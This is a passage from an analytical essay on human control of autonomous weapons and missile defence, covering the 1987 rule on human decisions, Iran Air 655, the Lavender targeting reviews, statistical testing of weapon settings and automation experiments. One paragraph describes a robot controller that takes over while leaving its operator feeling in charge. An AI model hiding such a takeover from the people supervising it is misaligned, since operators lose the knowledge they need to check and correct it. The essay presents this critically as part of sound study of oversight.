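Congress legislated on this decision in 1987, when President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was studying missile defences in space. The law, given in full in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Weapons development and procurement schedules* (2010), forbids federal agencies to plan, fund or support command and control systems that would let such defences open fire on ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The post-boost phase comes after the main motors stop, when the missile releases its warheads.

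The rule was probably still in force in 2025. The U.S. Code text that the Government Publishing Office issued that August lists it with no sign of repeal, while marking several other missile defence provisions as repealed. The same text includes a 2017 act directing the Missile Defense Agency to develop a space-based layer able to intercept missiles in the boost phase, so Congress asked for the weapon without removing the restriction. The rule may have changed since then, because the defence act for fiscal year 2026 updated national missile defence policy to reflect the goals of Golden Dome, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Strengthening Strategic Deterrence, Missile Defense, & National Defense Space Capabilities*.

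Whether three minutes is long enough to obey the rule depends on what the human decision has to cover. If an officer must approve each shot, three minutes might be just enough for one missile launched from a site that people are already watching, but not for fifty launched together. But the rule's wording does not require a separate decision for each missile, or set how soon before firing someone must decide. An officer who switched the defence on during a crisis, knowing that it would then fire by itself, would plausibly have made an affirmative decision. That would be much harder to argue for an official who had switched it on three years earlier and left it on permanently.

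People disagree about how much of Golden Dome's decision-making to automate. In *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, Sherman (2025) reports that Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, says massed missile attacks require command and control that makes decisions without human input. The U.S. Senate's *GOLDEN DOME Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Sullivan and Cramer, favours human control, at least in tone. Congress Docket's *A bill to improve the missile defense capabilities of the United States* summarises it as calling for command and control "with a clear human chain of command".

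Porter's position is compatible with the 1987 rule as long as a person decides to activate the boost-phase defence. A chain of command establishes who is responsible for the weapon's rules and who may switch it on, and it can exist even if nobody approves individual shots.

### Iran Air Flight 655

If short warning times force people to decide earlier, they lose the chance to judge the actual situation. How much that matters depends on how well they would have judged it. The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had that chance in 1988, but they mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down.

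On 3 July the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic. The airliner climbed along a civil air route with its transponder sending a civilian code. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes fired two missiles at it. All 290 people on board died.

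The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's accounts with data from the ship's Aegis system, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. One operator had reported a military code, perhaps because he had left his equipment set to query the area around the airport, where a military aircraft may have replied. A later explanation for the supposed descent is that the computer had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for an American aircraft descending somewhere else. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read that aircraft's altitude.

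The captain had a little under four minutes between hearing that the aircraft might be a threat and firing, compared with 62 seconds in the ship example. The correct information was on board throughout. The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led some of the crew to interpret the data as evidence of one. The large displays also did not show altitude, so crew members had to read it from a smaller screen and work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

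An automatic mode would not necessarily have done better. A rule based on the recorded altitude and code could have held fire, but one based on the operator's report of a military code could have made the same mistake faster. Still, the case weakens the assumption that judgement is best made at the last moment. The captain had made an important choice earlier that morning, when he took his ship into a gun battle beneath an air route. Before the shooting began, he could have considered what evidence he would need to fire at an aircraft on that route.

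### Designer or commander

When there is little time to react, people have to make decisions before the engagement, but either the designer or the commander can make them. Warning time alone doesn't determine who does. Aegis and Patriot both have to deal with missiles that leave a person almost no time, yet Aegis crews write many of their own rules, while Patriot crews could do little more than choose a mode.

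Decisions made before a launch are best divided according to who knows the relevant facts. The designer of an orbiting interceptor can establish years in advance how hot a missile's exhaust is and how quickly it accelerates. But a rocket carrying a satellite may look much the same in its first minute, and the designer cannot know that a space agency has announced a launch from a particular site for two o'clock that day. A commander can know this and tell the system to hold fire. The designer should therefore write the rule for recognising a missile, and the commander should be able to set the exemption, even though the interceptor has to apply both within the same few seconds.

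The time before an engagement also affects who decides how a system behaves. A ship's crew can rewrite its system's rules during a week's voyage to a new region, but a crew attacked an hour after switching on a new system will fight with the manufacturer's settings. Where attacks may come without notice, lack of time shifts decisions towards the designer, because the commander may never have a chance to change the defaults.

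### Orders written in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" to help commanders make these earlier decisions properly. It authorises what a machine may do while people cannot intervene. Devitt models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would replay a fast engagement in slow motion to think through each step, and speed up a long undersea patrol to keep their concentration. The document would state which missions and conditions it covers, how much risk the commander accepts, and what the machine must record. It would also separate the functions that the manufacturer designed from the behaviour that the commander authorised, so that after a fatal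 accident investigators could tell which of the two had introduced the rule that caused it.

Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that care directives, the medical precedent, often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and no conversation can cover every possibility. But Devitt argues that a machine can be limited to functions for which planning works, and that it will not depart from the agreed plan.

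That reply is only partly reassuring. A doctor who finds that a directive does not fit the patient's condition can stop and ask the family, but an interceptor will apply its rules even to a situation that nobody had in mind. Planners could easily miss such a situation. In one of Devitt's examples, an autonomous vessel on a secret patrol passes a boat full of stranded people, and helping them would reveal its position. Unless someone thought of this beforehand, the vessel will probably sail on. A directive therefore needs a fallback rule, such as holding fire, for situations that nobody rehearsed.

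Devitt also argues that commanders are not truly responsible for a directive if they signed it without the relevant facts. Designers therefore have a duty to tell commanders those facts, and they cannot transfer that duty by supplying a user manual. If a manufacturer knows that its software mistakes descending fighters for missiles and does not tell the commander, signing the directive does little to make the commander responsible.

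Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for a somewhat different idea. They object to the more familiar term "meaningful human control" because they think it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. They start from mission command, in which a leader states an operation's purpose and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve that purpose. Many Western armed forces say they follow this practice. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines can meet some of its principles only in certain contexts.

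The two proposals differ on how much the commander should spell out. Devitt expects orders for machines to contain more options and more detailed decision paths than orders for people, who can interpret what their commander wants. Under mission command, a commander sets the goal and leaves the method to the subordinate. A human lieutenant can work out the method from training and common sense, but a machine relies on its software, so an order to "protect the convoy" would leave the designer to decide what counts as a threat. For a missile defence system with seconds to act, Devitt's approach seems safer because it makes the commander look at the rules that will govern the shot. It is still only a proposal, and busy staff could sign off on those rules without examining them.

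### When the shortage of time is self-made

An incoming missile limits the time a crew has to decide. In other cases, an armed force creates the shortage itself by using a machine that produces decisions faster than its people can consider them. Faris (2026) compares the two situations in *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*. He sorts Israeli and Iranian systems by function and asks how many possible attacks each system generates in a given time and how long a person needs to examine one.

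Faris finds that people control the Iron Dome rocket defence by setting limits in advance on where the launchers stand, who may authorise firing, and which objects qualify as targets. Faris argues that making operators deliberate over each interception would not protect civilians any better. This argument is reasonable if the object really is a rocket, but less so for a system that may mistake an aircraft for a missile, as Patriot did in 2003.

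The worst loss of control that Faris documents involves Lavender, an Israeli program that does not itself fire. It reportedly scored the people of Gaza on how closely they resembled militants and listed about 37,000 as possible targets. Human reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Faris calls this "nominal authorisation", meaning that a person formally approves every target without weighing the decision.

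At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours of work. At ten minutes each they take about 6,200 hours, which 50 reviewers working eight hours a day could finish in a little over two weeks. Ten minutes may still be too short for a decision to kill someone. But an army in this position can add reviewers or produce fewer names, a choice the captain of a ship under missile attack does not have. Faris therefore recommends that armed forces limit how many targets the system may nominate, based on how many their reviewers can properly examine, and make the system withhold further names until a minimum time has passed. Both settings are meant to preserve time for in-the-moment decisions.

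The evidence is limited because Faris worked alone from secondary sources and found no Iranian interception system with enough public information to assess. Several sources describe the very short reviews, but there is no official record of them. Faris says the ratio of volume to time may limit human control, but gives no figure at which control fails.

### What a veto of a few seconds can do

Critics of automatic weapons object that a person with three seconds to stop an attack does not control it. They are correct if control means judging whether the attack is right. An operator cannot check an altitude or call another ship in that time and will nearly always have to accept the computer's classification, so calling the operator the safeguard mainly helps to decide whom to blame afterwards.

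A minimum decision time is one possible remedy. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, so that operators do not approve attacks without thinking. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not apply to defensive systems that have to act quickly. The exclusion is sensible, since the crew in the ship example has only three seconds for each of four fast missiles, but it means the rule would not help the operators with the least time. Five seconds is not much of a safeguard for other operators either. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and the crew of the Vincennes had several, yet both fired in error.

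A short veto still has some value as an emergency brake when the reason to stop is obvious and the operator does not have to interpret anything, for example when a friendly pilot shouts over the radio. The crew can prepare by agreeing beforehand which events require an immediate halt, and by allowing whoever notices one to stop the firing without asking permission. If they have to work out during the attack who may press the button, they will use up their three seconds. On the USS Gettysburg, a call to stop shooting did not lead to a prompt order to cease fire.

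## How complex machines and surroundings shift the balance

Time pressure determines how early people have to settle a weapon's behaviour, but complexity affects who can settle it well, even with months to spare. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes the complexity of a machine from that of its surroundings. Users of a complex machine cannot foresee what a change to its settings will do, which is a reason to leave its behaviour to the designer. But if the surroundings are complex, the designer cannot foresee the situation, which is a reason to leave more to the user.

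Even a very simple machine can cause unintended harm in complex surroundings. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of anti-radiation missiles, which generally home in on the strongest radio source in their field of view and cannot tell a military source from a civilian one. Only the user knows what surroundings the missile is about to enter. In an empty desert with one enemy radar, it does what its users want, but near an airport it may destroy a civilian radar without malfunctioning.

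Designers often respond to complex surroundings by building a more capable machine. According to Scharre, such a machine can cope with more situations but is harder to predict, even for well-trained operators.

### The same label in two places

Suppose that a weapon's software correctly flags 95 per cent of hostile objects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of all others, wherever it is used. How far a user can trust a "hostile" label still depends on what share of the objects it encounters are hostile.

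| Out of 10,000 objects | If half are hostile | If 1% are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile objects | 5,000 | 100 |
| Hostile objects labelled hostile | 4,750 | 95 |
| Other objects labelled hostile | 250 | 495 |
| Share of "hostile" labels that are right | 95% | 16% |

A robot programmed to fire at everything labelled hostile would be right 19 times out of 20 in the first setting, but in the second it would attack about five harmless objects for every hostile one.

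The designer could make the rule stricter by requiring a second, independent sensor with the same error rates to agree. About 78 per cent of the weapon's attacks in the second place would then be right, which is much better but still too low for the weapon to fire without a further check. But in both places the weapon would miss almost 10 per cent of hostile objects instead of 5, which would nearly double the number of missiles getting through during a mass attack. No single firing rule suits both places, and the designer does not know which one the weapon will be in.

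Very low error rates can also mislead. Scharre observes that officials would probably refuse to deploy a weapon with a 1 in 10 chance of hitting a friend, but might consider 1 in 10,000 fairly safe. Whether it is safe depends on how many chances the weapon has to make a mistake. At the lower rate, counting each flight as one chance gives about four errors for the 2003 war in Iraq. But the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and every million observations would produce a hundred errors. A test report is of little use to a commander if it gives the error rate without saying what counts as one chance.

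### Ten switches

Adding adjustable settings quickly makes a machine impossible to test, even though these figures might seem to favour making everything adjustable. Ten settings with two positions each can be combined in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, and every further two-position setting doubles the number.

A weapon that fails in 1 per cent of trials has a 0.99ⁿ chance of completing *n* trials without a failure, which drops below 5 per cent at 299 trials. After about 300 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. A fixed design needs 300 trials, but the adjustable weapon needs about 307,000 if each of the 1,024 configurations might behave differently. At ten trials a day, testing would take a month for the fixed design and 84 years for the adjustable one. Even then, if every configuration had a 1 per cent failure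 rate, about 50 would pass by luck.

The comparison slightly overstates the fixed design's advantage, because its 300 trials apply only to the conditions in which they took place. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of a rifle, which may jam more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine keeps the sand out of it. A fixed weapon meant for five regions might need 1,500 trials. That is still far fewer than 307,000, but if the weapon fails in one region, its users cannot adjust it.

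### Testing pairs of settings

Software engineers can reasonably argue that testers need far fewer than 307,000 trials, because most faults do not depend on all ten settings at once. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes studies in which one or two factors caused most failures. A program might fail, for example, only when the altitude is zero and a volume is below 2.2. To find such faults, testers need to try every pair of values together, and a single configuration of ten switches covers 45 pairs. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows that six well-chosen configurations cover every combination of positions for every pair of switches. At 300 trials each, that makes 1,800 trials.

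This greatly weakens the case for pre-programming everything but does not remove it. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which testing pairs of settings was enough to detect over 70 per cent of faults, combinations of three about 90 per cent, and combinations of six nearly all. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009), reprinted in LogiGear Magazine, mentions a medical device with an error that testing pairs could easily miss, because it involved four conditions at once, one of them that 31 days had elapsed.

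Testers can cover larger combinations of settings, but this takes more trials. NIST (2016) knew of no failure that involved more than six factors. Six two-position switches can be set in 64 ways, so covering every combination of them takes at least 64 configurations and, at 300 trials each, at least 19,200 trials. *T-Wise Presence Condition Coverage and Sampling for Configurable Systems* (2022) states that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings in each. Weapons also have settings that must never occur together. Serra and colleagues note that finding the smallest set of tests is easy without such forbidden pairs but NP-hard with them, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

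Results from real control software are less encouraging. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) applied the method to 37 programs from a train's control system. The researchers made 1,368 faulty versions, for instance by replacing one logical operation with another. Tests of pairs caught an average of 52 per cent of the faults in each program, and tests of four-way combinations about 60 per cent. The researchers had expected more than 90 per cent. Planted faults may differ from those that programmers make, so the figures are not directly comparable with NIST's. But the researchers point out that these programs depend on when each input arrives, which a list of combinations leaves out. A weapon that tracks moving objects also depends on the timing of its inputs.

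Even better test coverage would not show where a program's intended behaviour will surprise its operators, because software tests check for departures from the specification. In the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, the fatal pair of settings was automatic mode and launchers at "ready". A test of pairs would have included it, and the tester would have recorded a pass when the launcher fired, because the designers intended that behaviour, although the officer who gave the order did not expect it.

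### Brittle programs and linked failures

Brittleness is a program's tendency to fail in unusual or ambiguous situations it was not written for. According to Scharre, machines are both reliable and brittle because they do exactly what people programmed them to do. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line. The designers obviously knew about the line, but their tests had not shown what the software would do there.

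More careful programming reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. Scharre cites rates of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines of code after rigorous testing. At those rates, a program of 20 million lines, slightly fewer than the F-35 fighter has, would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors.

People can sometimes compensate for a program's errors because they know things that the program does not take into account. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. A designer could have written a rule to treat very small attacks as suspect, but only after anticipating this kind of error.

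Petrov had a few minutes to decide, but Scharre is more worried about systems in which one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Engineers call this tight coupling. Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are "normal" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that even if they are rare, they will happen over a long enough time.

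Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several minor faults were dangerous only in combination. A leaking seal let moisture into another system, which shut off the cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. A second valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that the first valve was closed, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that the second was open.

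Settings can combine in the same way, as the Patriot's mode and launcher status did. The danger is greatest when the weapon acts immediately, because the user cannot correct a bad combination before it does damage. Adjustable behaviour is therefore safer in a weapon that pauses between shots. Scharre compares the person who approves each engagement to a circuit breaker on a stock exchange, which halts trading when prices fall too fast. The Patriot crews did not prevent the first mistakes, but they could stop the weapon afterwards, and Scharre thinks a fully autonomous version might have shot down many more aircraft.

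Fixed behaviour carries its own risk because every copy of the weapon has the same faults. Scharre points out that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once, but thousands of identical machines could. An enemy who works out a fixed rule can also exploit it against every copy. If crews in different places use different settings, a trick that works against one battery may not work against the next. This protection is only partial, because the batteries still share most of their software.

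Perrow's theory does not predict how often accidents will happen, and a well-run organisation can make them very rare. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme covering design, materials, construction and testing, and has never lost a submarine certified under it. This record is evidence that careful work by designers can help prevent accidents. However, Scharre doubts that many armed forces could apply the same standards to all their autonomous weapons. These weapons also face enemies who try to make them fail, a problem submarine safety officers do not have in peacetime.

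### Rules that nobody wrote

An engineer can read the rules in the weapons discussed so far. ARI contrasts the if-then code of Aegis and Patriot, which investigators can trace after an accident, with machine learning. In machine learning, an automatic procedure adjusts a program's internal numbers until its answers match a large number of examples. Developers choose the examples and the procedure, but they do not write the resulting rule and often cannot explain it, and the user cannot see it.

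The choice of examples therefore becomes one of the designer's most important decisions. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to find objects in drone footage, at first had suitable training data only from the Middle East and Afghanistan. ARI reports that it was not much use when the Americans tried to monitor the movement of refugees after Russia invaded Ukraine. The remedy was to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data, since there was no programming error to fix and no setting could have corrected the problem.

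A natural setting for such a system is a confidence threshold, such as letting the weapon fire only if the software is at least 95 per cent confident. But software can be wrong even when its confidence is high. Scharre describes a 2015 study in which image-recognition networks identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Those errors would have passed the threshold. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but in 2026 ARI still regards confident mistakes on inputs unlike the training data as a central risk.

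An enemy can also cause such mistakes deliberately. Researchers have used pieces of tape to make a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Such deception also undermines the base-rate calculation, because a 5 per cent error rate measured on ordinary objects is a poor guide to how often the software will misclassify objects altered to deceive it.

Retraining blurs the line between designer and user. In Ukraine, the users could notice that Maven did not work, but changing it required new data and more training. Retraining may also alter behaviour that was sound, so testers would have to repeat their 300 trials. A weapon that changed its own rules during a mission would be worse still. Schraagen expects commanders to reject such weapons because they could not predict the weapons' behaviour or be sure it would follow the rules of engagement.

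*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects that a system can be opaque and still reliable. Armies use dogs and soldiers without being able to inspect their minds. This is a fair point, and it suggests judging learned software by its record. But a handler gets to know a dog over months in many different places. Maven's users could have learned little about how it would perform in Ukraine from a record in Afghanistan. A flaw in software, unlike one dog's bad habit, can also affect every machine that runs it.

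ARI proposes that Congress require a "model card" before the Pentagon awards a contract. The card would list the tests, training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. A card showing that all the images came from Afghanistan would have been a clear warning. But a card can't list undiscovered failures, so the user's best protection may still be to restrict where the weapon operates.

### Better settings

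Designers can reduce the number of settings. Three two-way settings give only eight configurations, which would take 2,400 trials to test fully. But few settings are not enough, as Patriot's coarse choice between modes showed. Each setting should also be based on something the user is likely to know. A crew may not know whether a "detection threshold" should be 0.6 or 0.8, but it can estimate whether hostile objects will be common or rare. The software can then work out how much evidence to require before firing.

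Such a setting would make good use of what both sides know, but a single wrong entry could do great harm. If a crew chose "common" during a missile attack and forgot to change it when civilian flights resumed, the weapon in the earlier example would accept 495 false labels for every 10,000 objects. The setting should therefore expire after a few hours, or whenever radar traffic changes sharply.

Safe defaults help when users have not made a choice or when something has failed. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a drone that normally checks a target using its own image recognition, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses contact and has only its own sensors, it may no longer have enough evidence to attack and may have to withdraw. The base-rate example supports this, since a single source was right only 16 per cent of the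 time when hostile objects were rare.

Holding fire is not always the safe choice, however. A ship's gun that stopped whenever a data link failed could leave the crew defenceless against a missile. Scharre accepts that a "fail-deadly" weapon, which keeps attacking after losing contact, may sometimes carry less overall risk for friendly forces. The designer should probably set a cautious default and let a commander change it for a particular mission.

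Another remedy is to limit how far users can adjust a setting. Schraagen cites a shift in safety engineering from preventing individual failures to enforcing constraints on what a system can do. A designer might let a crew choose the minimum speed at which an object counts as a missile, but only between 300 and 900 metres a second. That leaves fewer values to test, and nobody could set the speed so low that a landing jet would count as a missile. But any such limit depends on the designer's guess about the surroundings. If the enemy began to use slow drones, the crew could not lower the minimum enough to include them until the designer changed the software.

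Some limits can change with the surroundings instead. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, automatically creates a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft. An operator then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The designer wrote the rule once, and it applies wherever the aircraft are. But it works only if the system has data showing which aircraft are friendly, and the crew of the USS Gettysburg lacked that information.

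Finally, the weapon can show users what a setting will do before they apply it. Schraagen describes a procedure in which software helps draw up a plan and the commander adjusts or approves it before it goes to the drone or robot. An air defence system could replay the previous day's radar recordings under the new settings and list everything it would have fired at. The person using the weapon would then see the effect of a combination of settings, which tests of pairs miss. In 2003, a warning that launchers would fire as soon as they were ready might have saved the F-18. Such previews would also be useful for learned software, which has no readable rule to check.

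Previewing a setting on recorded flights is much more likely to reveal a problem than to prove the setting safe. If 300 recorded flights produce no false alarms, the crew can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below 1 per cent, which could still mean up to ten false alarms on average over the next 1,000 flights. The recordings also cannot include tactics that the enemy has yet to try.

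## Experiments on people who adjust automation themselves

Good settings help only if people can change them sensibly while attending to other things. Psychologists and engineers have studied this for more than thirty years, mostly in simulator experiments with volunteers. The experiments vary how much of the work the machine does and who can change that amount.

### Fixed, adaptable and self-adjusting

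Fixed automation always does the same share of the work. *What to Automate* (2013) calls this the traditional approach, in which designers choose which mental task the machine supports, such as sensing or deciding, and how much control it has. With adaptable automation, the human changes the level or the rules during use. Self-adjusting automation makes these changes itself, for instance by taking over a task when the operator falls behind. Researchers usually call it "adaptive", which is easy to confuse with "adaptable". Some systems let either the person or the machine make the change, which is called mixed initiative.

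"Variable autonomy" is a broader term for any machine whose independence can change. In *Let Me Take Over* (2021), Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues distinguish such machines by what changes, who changes it, and how, why and when it changes. An Aegis crew that writes a doctrine statement before a deployment changes what the system may do, as a precaution. A drone that takes over steering when its operator stops responding changes its own share of the tasks mid-flight, to correct a problem. Both systems have variable autonomy, but an experiment on one would reveal little about the other. Most experiments described here concern changes during a mission.

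Palar, Terres and de Oliveira (2020), in *Human–Robot Interface for Embedding Sliding Adjustable Autonomy Methods*, built a self-adjusting control system for a robot that climbs gas storage tanks to inspect the welds. The system takes more control only when the operator's steering endangers the task, and it leaves the operator with the impression of being in charge. That impression is probably harmless on a storage tank, but it would be dangerous with a weapon, because an operator who does not know that the machine has taken over has no reason to check what it is doing.

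Palar and colleagues also summarise a comparison by Hardin and Goodrich, in which 200 simulated robots searched for five missing people. The robots, the operator or both could adjust the robots' autonomy. Letting both adjust it worked better when the simulation included a stand-in for the operator's prior knowledge. In another experiment they describe, two robots carried objects together, and the team finished faster and dropped less when the researchers matched the robots' autonomy to the operator's measured skill than when they kept it fixed. Fixed automation therefore has viable alternatives, but robots that search the wrong place can search again, while an attack on the wrong vehicle cannot be undone.

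### Calling a play

The best-known work on adaptable automation is by the engineer Christopher Miller and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, they argue that people should instruct machines much as they delegate to other people, and that this can improve performance, spread the workload and help operators keep track of events. Their system, Playbook, borrows from team sports. A "play" is a short name for a goal and a rough method that everyone on the team has learned beforehand.

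Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, uses the example of the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which many players run far downfield and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The captain can simply call the play and leave the details to the team, or add instructions, such as which four players should run where. Each added instruction takes more time and effort. The instructions can never be complete, because delegating would then become programming. Footballers know without being told that they must not shoot the other team, but a machine has only the background rules its designers gave it. Miller suggests that the machine should at least warn about conflicts with those rules, for example when a play would use up the fuel a drone needs to get home.

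*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with a simple delegation interface. One person commanded up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. Participants could call plays, steer robots by hand from point to point, or do both. In the first experiment, the opponents attacked or defended unpredictably, and participants who had the delegation interface won more often and finished sooner. In the second, participants did best when they could mix plays with manual control, though they reported a slightly higher workload.

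The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how detailed the commands could be and whether one play could direct several robots. The flexible interfaces were better when participants commanded four robots, but no better when they commanded eight robots.

A calculation with invented numbers suggests why. Suppose each robot needs a new command every minute, calling a play takes 3 seconds, and giving detailed instructions takes 15. An operator who wants to keep 24 seconds of each minute free for watching the game has 36 seconds for commands. With four robots, that is enough to give detailed instructions to two and call plays for the other two. With eight, it is enough to give detailed instructions to one and call plays for the other seven. The operator therefore has less time to use the interface's flexibility as the number of robots grows.

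### Twelve gamers and an armed drone

A later experiment by Fern, Draper and colleagues, *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (2018), came closer to an armed mission. Six pairs of young men took part, and each pair shared three or five simulated drones. None of the men had military or flying experience, but all played video games for at least ten hours a week. The pairs looked for armed targets, tracked other military vehicles, marked civilian ones, and answered text messages. Before attacking, they had to confirm the target through a second drone's camera.

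Each pair worked in three modes. In manual mode they steered every drone and camera themselves. In a second mode they also had camera tools, such as one that pointed two cameras at the same spot. In Playbook mode they could instead call one of three plays, which sent drones to watch a place, patrol a route or prepare an attack. The attack play locked the cameras on the target and put the laser and missile on standby, but the participant still had to fire.

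| | Manual | Camera tools | Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed targets correctly attacked | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack in the urban area | 65 s | 32 s | 33 s |
| Civilian vehicles correctly marked | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Time to answer a message | 28 s | 32 s | 24 s |
| Overall score | 62% | 48% | 66% |

Fern and colleagues conclude that Playbook performed better overall, but its overall score was not statistically significantly higher than that of manual control. Reported workload did not differ significantly between the modes either. The clearest gain was in speed. In the urban area, Playbook halved the time to attack by automating the preparation, while the operator still decided whether to fire. On the road, the time to attack did not differ significantly.

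The scoring also shows how mild the stakes were. A correct attack earned 50 points and attacking the wrong vehicle lost 100, so a participant who hit two armed targets and one innocent driver broke even on those three attacks. People who expect an inquiry, or who know they may kill someone, might check more carefully and take longer, or they might freeze. The experiment cannot show which is more likely.

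### The price of adjusting

Participants found the camera tools about as easy to use as the plays, but correctly attacked only about half as many targets with them. Fern and colleagues suggest that the purpose of each tool was less obvious, and that working it out may have taken up participants' attention. Designers who ask crews whether they like a new setting should therefore also measure how well crews perform with it.

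Even a familiar setting takes time to change. If a change takes 20 seconds and then saves 2 seconds on each object, the operator saves time overall only after more than ten objects. The need to adjust is often greatest when many objects arrive at once, which is also when the operator has the least time to do it. In the earlier example of a ship under attack, the crew had 12 seconds to decide about a single fast missile, so they could not have finished a 20-second change.

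Luo, Hao and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion in *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, a review covering the military, medicine, management and manufacturing. They argue that for real-time combat, designers have to establish beforehand how people and machines will work together, because there is no time to negotiate it for each decision. Plays are one way to do this. The designer and the user work out the details in advance, and the operator only has to choose a play. This depends on somebody having prepared a suitable one. The three plays in the drone experiment matched the participants' tasks very closely, but an enemy would try to prevent such a match.

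### When the automation fails

Operators are there partly for when automation fails, so experiments in which it works miss part of what matters. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that more automation improves results when it works but worsens them when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the observation that taller trees fall harder. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more of a task or takes over later stages of it, such as choosing an action.

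The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues, which combined 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). More automation generally improved routine performance, with an average of 0.51. It tended to worsen performance after a breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand again, with an average of −0.34. Awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased, with an average of −0.29, although only five of the eleven experiments that measured it found a loss.

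The trade-off appeared much steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. For these experiments, the average for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. In an engagement, the step from analysis to choosing an action is the step from classifying an object to deciding whether to attack it. The finding seems to support letting a machine classify objects but leaving the decision to people. The evidence is limited, however, because only two of the six experiments in this comparison measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group.

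Two of the 18 experiments involved simulated drones, and neither fits the general pattern. Cummings and Mitchell (2007) found that the degree of automation affected neither routine performance nor awareness. In a drone-routing experiment by Calhoun, Draper and Ruff, people with more automation did worse even while the automation was working. Two experiments are too few to overturn the average of all 18, but these two are the closest to armed drones.

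Most of the participants in the meta-analysis were students, so it matters whether professionals show the same trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the effect. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, also used experts and a complex simulation, but confirmed some of the laboratory results. Despite this dispute, others treat the trade-off as established, including Johnson (2025) in a paper on industrial work.

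A weapon's failure can also be harder to notice than a breakdown in these experiments, which is usually obvious because the machine stops helping and the participant has to take over. When Patriot misclassified the Tornado in 2003, the system kept working and showed a hostile missile on the screen. Operators have to notice a failure before they can recover from it, so the experiments' figures for breakdowns may understate how hard it is to recover when a weapon fails.

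### Approving and vetoing

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) provides some evidence on how approving each shot, as in semi-automatic mode, affects an operator's attention. Twelve professional pilots flew a simulator in which they had to follow a course, monitor their instruments and attack targets. Sometimes they did everything by hand. In partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot released the weapon. In full automation, the computer carried out the whole attack.

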